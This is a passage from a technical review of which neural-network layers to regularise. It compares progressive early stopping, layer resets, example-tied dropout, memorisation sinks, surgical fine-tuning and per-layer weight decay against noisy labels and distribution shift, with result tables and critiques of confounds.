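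They tested this by adding a term to the loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. If the perturbations for a class share no pattern, the network should have no trigger to learn. The network did not collapse, and its accuracy against ten-step PGD was 34.0% at the end of training instead of 0%.

Fine-tuning a collapsed network on ordinary images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to recur when single-step training resumed. Zhao and colleagues therefore also propose a penalty on weights far from their layer's average. They argue that making all weights resistant to perturbation, as Lin and colleagues do, limits how well a network can fit ordinary images.

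The penalty applies the same rule to every layer, so nobody has to choose the layers in advance. If unusually large weights develop mainly in early layers, as Lin and colleagues found, the penalty may still act most strongly there.

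## Which layers to regularise against wrong labels and in fine-tuning

The case for regularising late layers is simpler when nobody attacks the network, because early layers then need no protection for the sake of robustness. If late layers memorise wrong labels, training them less or resetting them should help. When a trained network is fine-tuned on a small new dataset, the best choice of layers to freeze depends on how the new data differ from the old.

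### Training late layers for fewer epochs

Early stopping limits memorisation because networks tend to fit correct labels first. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) argued that one stopping point does not suit every layer. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels for various numbers of epochs, froze the layers up to the 9th or the 17th, and retrained the rest on correct labels. The more layers they froze, the fewer epochs of initial training it took for accuracy to peak, and the further it fell afterwards. The peak came earliest and the fall was largest when they retrained no layers.

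This test favours early layers. Freezing nine layers leaves nine others to retrain on correct labels, while freezing 17 leaves only the classifier. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much of the network could be retrained.

Their method, progressive early stopping, works as follows for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

1. Train the whole network on the noisy labels for 25 epochs.
2. Freeze everything before the last stage, reset the last stage and the classifier, and train these for 7 epochs.
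3. Freeze the last stage too, reset the classifier and train it for 5 epochs.

Bai and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other class with equal probability, pair noise always changes it to the next class in the list, and image-dependent noise varies with the features of the image. These are the accuracies on test images:

| Label noise | Whole network stopped at epoch 25 | Progressive early stopping | Ordinary training, 200 epochs | Progressive stopping, then training on selected images |
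|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 84.0% | 92.4% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 70.8% | 75.9% | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| Pair, 45% | 60.6% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88.4% |
| Image-dependent, 20% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Image-dependent, 40% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 89.7% |

Progressive stopping beat stopping the whole network by 1.8 to 5.1 points, but the two methods also differed in learning rate and optimiser. At epoch 25 the network was still training at a rate of 0.1, whereas the two later steps used another optimiser at a rate of 0.0001. Lowering the rate often raises accuracy by itself. Ordinary training, which also lowers its rate, came within a point of progressive stopping in three of the five rows, although these figures come from a separate experiment. Training the whole network for 12 more epochs at the low rate would show how much the choice of layers contributed.

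Most of the improvement in the last column comes from selecting images. Bai and colleagues keep the images whose given label matches the network's prediction and continue training on those. Progressive stopping improves the selection. With 50% symmetric noise, it kept 81% of the correctly labelled images instead of 75%, and about 95% of the kept labels were correct in both cases.

Other researchers still stop training all layers at the same time. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) chooses that time by tracking how the network's predictions on the training images change.

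### Resetting late layers

Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, proposed a remedy for after training, which is to put the last few layers back to their starting weights. They trained networks of five fully connected layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 epochs, with various shares of the labels shuffled. They then reset one layer at a time and calculated

contribution = (loss with the layer reset) − (loss of the trained network)

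A positive value means that training the layer helped. Late layers contributed little to fitting the training labels when few were wrong, and more as label noise increased. Early layers mostly made positive contributions and late layers negative ones, both on test images and on training images with their correct labels restored.

Wang and Yang report these results as losses, without accuracies for each noise rate, which weakens the case for their remedy. Resetting a late layer probably makes the network less confident, which can lower the loss without improving accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues' rewinding of VGG-16 is better evidence because they measured accuracy.

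Other methods reset layers repeatedly during training. The one introduced in *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) first keeps only the earliest block and resets everything after it, then keeps two blocks, and so on towards the output. It resembles FOMO but resets whole layers. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, compared it with a method that treats all layers alike:

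θ ← 0.4 θ + 0.1 θ_new

where θ_new is a fresh set of random weights. They trained over 15,000 models, gave every method about the same number of training steps, and on CIFAR tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each. These are the results for a ResNet-18 with correct labels, where "full" means random changes to the images, a falling learning rate and weight decay:

| Resets | CIFAR-10, no other regularisation | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-100, no other regularisation | CIFAR-100, full |
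|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 95.0% | 55.5% | 77.9% |
| Late layers | 87.6% | 94.7% | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| All layers, partly | 88.8% | 94.7% | 63.1% | 77.5% |

Zaidi and colleagues found that, with correct labels, resetting late layers was never clearly better than partly resetting all layers, and neither method helped a fully regularised network. When they gave 20% or 40% of the training images random labels, both methods helped even with full regularisation, and resetting late layers worked better. Ordinary training still did worse than resetting when it was shortened.

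Because the methods were tuned equally, this is the strongest evidence so far for regularising late layers against wrong labels, but it does not isolate the effect of layer position. The late-layer method erases the weights it resets, rescales the early blocks and adds a normalisation step, whereas the other method keeps 40% of every weight. Resetting only early layers would have been a useful control.

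### Reserving neurons for memorised examples

The authors of *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* inferred from their experiments that strongly regularising only a few layers may not be the best approach, though they did not test this. Their alternative, example-tied dropout, reserves some neurons in every layer for memorisation:

1. In each layer, choose a fixed share of neurons that stay active for every example. These are the generalisation neurons.
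2. Assign each training example a small set of the remaining neurons, its memorisation neurons.
3. During training, pass each example through the generalisation neurons and its own memorisation neurons only.
4. After training, switch off all the memorisation neurons.

Every example updates the generalisation neurons, so they tend to learn features that many examples share, while each example's own neurons can learn what is peculiar to it. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which labels are wrong or which layers memorise.

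Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 this way with 10% of the labels wrong:

| Dataset | Memorisation neurons | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | on | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| | off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | on | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| | off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | on | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
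| | off | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

For mislabelled images, the table gives the percentage on which the network reproduced the wrong label. The 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to the rate expected without memorisation. A network that misclassifies 17.3% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would reproduce the assigned wrong label about 1.9% of the time.

Switching off the neurons also lowered accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images by 9 points. Most of the images the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. Feldman and Zhang found that removing such images from training can reduce test accuracy, but here the benefit of forgetting the wrong labels was larger.

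Networks with ordinary dropout, or with most of their connections removed, still reproduced over 99% of the wrong labels, so having fewer active neurons does not explain the result. The method also worked with different proportions of generalisation neurons. As the proportion rose from 10% to 60%, accuracy on correctly labelled images rose from 84.2% to 93.0%, and the share of wrong labels reproduced rose only from 2.9% to 4.9%.

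Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, adapted the idea to language models, for text that appears many times in the training data. They first tried a stricter separation, in which repeated passages could update only the memorisation neurons and all other text only the general ones. The model learned less well because its general neurons could not learn from the repeated passages. Removing the memorisation neurons also harmed its performance, since the two groups had adapted to each other.

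Their final method instead lets every passage train the shared neurons. In the feedforward part of each layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and the other 30% form a pool of "sinks". Each passage has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of the pool whenever the passage appears. Updates from all the other text tend to undo what the shared neurons have memorised about one passage. The sinks are active less often, so memorised details survive there, and one can delete all the sinks after training.

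Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on 100 short stories repeated 128 times each, mixed with 20,000 others. Ordinary training reduced the loss on the repeated stories almost to zero. With the sinks deleted, the loss on those stories was about 66% of that of a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. These models predicted unseen stories about as well as models given ordinary training on data with the same repeats.

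The method depends on recognising repeated passages. It still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well when 50% were. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss but did not try to extract the passages with adversarial prompts. Such prompts had recovered supposedly removed text from other models.

### Choosing layers to fine-tune

People often fine-tune only the last few layers of a trained network, on the assumption that early features remain useful. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this by tuning one block of layers at a time and freezing the rest. The best block depended on what had changed:

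- **The input.** For images with blur, noise or other corruptions, tuning the first block worked best.
- **The features.** When the classes stayed the same but contained different kinds of object, such as other vegetables, a middle or later block worked best.
- **The output.** When the relation between features and labels changed, tuning only the last layer worked best. In one test, they reversed the numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes, so that class 0 became class 9.

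The table compares tuning only the best block with tuning the whole network. Auto-RGN automatically gives a higher learning rate to layers whose gradient is large relative to their weights.

| New data | What changed | No tuning | All layers | Best block | Auto-RGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | input | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | input | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
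| Living-17 | features | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | features | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, classes reversed | output | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Waterbirds | output | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | output | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for each choice and picked the best block on held-out images from the new data. Choosing among several blocks gives block tuning more attempts than tuning the whole network, so its smallest gains may not mean much. The finding that the first block is best for one kind of change and the last layer for another is more convincing. A block has the same number of weights whatever the new data, so its size cannot explain this difference.

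A two-layer network shows why position matters here. Let

f(x) = vᵀ φ(Bx)

where B holds the first layer's weights, v the last layer's, and φ is ReLU. Suppose every input x becomes Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, while there may be no v that does so. If every correct output is instead multiplied by t, replacing v with tv solves the problem. Changing B may not. With positive v and t = −1, for instance, the network would need negative outputs, which ReLU and positive weights cannot produce.

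Lee and colleagues also proved that tuning both layers on a few examples can be worse than tuning only the first. The last layer changes to fit the new examples and then no longer suits features those examples lack. Freezing layers therefore acts as regularisation, and its advantage on corrupted CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of new images grew.

The best layers to tune do not always show where a problem lies. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network's first block, tuning that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 33.7% for tuning the last layer. But when they damaged the last layer, tuning the preceding block gave 92.0%, about the same as the 91.8% from tuning the damaged layer.

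Recent studies of language models disagree about which layers to tune. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends tuning the middle 60% of layers, which gave a 10.2% gain over tuning all layers when tested on a set of mathematics problems. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) studies LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small matrices added to its layers. Adding them only to the highest-scoring half of the layers improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.9 points on all eight models tested. However, this also halves the number of added matrices, which could reduce overfitting no matter which layers were chosen.

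*S0 Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing equal-sized groups of layers in the model Qwen3.5-4B, each with eight layers and 4.2 million adjustable parameters. On a programming test, tuning the early group raised the score by 23.8 points, the middle group by 19.0 and the late group by 13.1. Tuning all three together raised it by 22.6. Position evidently mattered more than the number of parameters, but each figure comes from a single run. With LoRA, the gain on the same test ranged from 9.5 to 20.2 points across four runs.

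Small gains from choosing layers can easily be due to chance. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tested all 35 ways of choosing three of an image classifier's seven layer groups, using the same procedure and starting network each time. Accuracy changed by only about 0.2 points in either direction, and the groups picked by diagnostic measures had no reliable advantage. One combination had removed 22 errors in an earlier experiment but removed only nine under this procedure. These results are compatible with the much larger differences found by Lee and colleagues, whose networks had to adapt to new data.

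### Weight decay and learning rates for each layer

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, so each update shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Suppose someone applies it with the same λ to the first stage of a ResNet-18 in one run and to the last stage in another:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights constrained | 147,456 | 8,388,608 | 57 |
| Sum of squared weights at the start | 512 | 5,120 | 10 |

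The second row assumes He initialisation, which makes the squared weights of each filter add up to about 2. Stage 1 has 256 filters and stage 4 has 2,560, including those on its shortcut.

If decay on stage 4 reduces memorisation more than decay on stage 1, the reason may be that stage 4 has more weights, as with resets. Raising λ tenfold for stage 1 would equalise the initial penalties, but it would also make each weight there shrink ten times as fast. A fairer test would apply the same λ to all 147,456 weights in stage 1 and to the same number chosen at random from stage 4 (1.8% of its weights). Another would tune λ for each stage until both networks fit the correctly labelled images equally well, then compare how many wrong labels each had memorised.

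Recent methods set the strength of decay automatically, and their results show how hard it is to make the comparison fair. Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *OUIDecay*, measure how evenly each neuron divides a batch of images into those that activate it and those that do not. Layer i then receives

λ_i = λ · [0.67 + 4.33 · (u_i − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)]

where u_i is the layer's average score. Across four convolutional networks, each with two values of λ, this gave the lowest loss on held-out images in seven of eight cases, including one tie with uniform decay.

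But a layer gets more than the base strength λ unless its score is in the lowest 7.6% of the range, so the adaptive method probably increases total decay. Uniform decay also did better at the higher λ than at the lower one in all four networks. In MobileNetV2, raising uniform decay fivefold gave a loss of 0.35, slightly better than the adaptive method's 0.36 at the lower λ. The adaptive method reached 0.33 at the higher λ. Comparing the adaptive method with uniform decay of the same average strength would show whether the distribution of decay over layers matters.

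He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDecay*, used a similar rule for language models, based on how strongly a few directions dominate each weight matrix. It gives less decay to the attention matrices that compare tokens and more to the feedforward matrices, so it depends on what a matrix does as well as on its layer. They tried three strengths of uniform decay for each model size. These are the best results for each method, in perplexity, where lower values mean better predictions:

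| Model size (weights) | Best uniform decay | Best adaptive decay | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 32.39 | 31.56 | 2.6% |
| 135 million | 22.99 | 22.55 | 1.9% |
| 350 million | 16.74 | 16.66 | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 14.66 | 14.55 | 0.8% |

The strongest uniform decay tried worked best for the two smaller models, so an even stronger one might have reduced the gap. For the two larger models, the middle strength worked best, and the improvement was below 1%.

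Layer-wise learning-rate decay raises the same difficulty. It multiplies the learning rate by a fixed factor for each step back from the output, so that early layers change less. In a 12-layer network with a factor of 0.70, the first layer learns at 2% of the last layer's rate, and the average across all layers is 27% of the last layer's rate. Any effect could therefore come from slower learning overall rather than from slowing the early layers most.

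*Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compared layer-wise learning-rate decay factors when fine-tuning the vision transformer EVA-02 on microscope images. The same learning rate for every layer gave 91.0% accuracy, a factor of 0.85 gave 91.1%, and a factor of 0.70, from the model's original training recipe, gave 90.5%. *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) criticises layer-selection methods for ignoring that the best layers depend on settings such as the learning rate.

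*Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) points out that when layerwise learning rates are compared with a uniform rate, the effect of changing the overall rate can be mistaken for the effect of treating layers differently. Weight decay makes the two harder to separate because it changes each layer's effective learning rate. The earlier results it lists conflict. One study reported that separate rates for each module cut training time by 27%, and another reported a reduction in loss of up to 6%. A third searched over rates for four groups of modules, found that the loss changed by at most 0.01, and recommended a single rate for the whole network.
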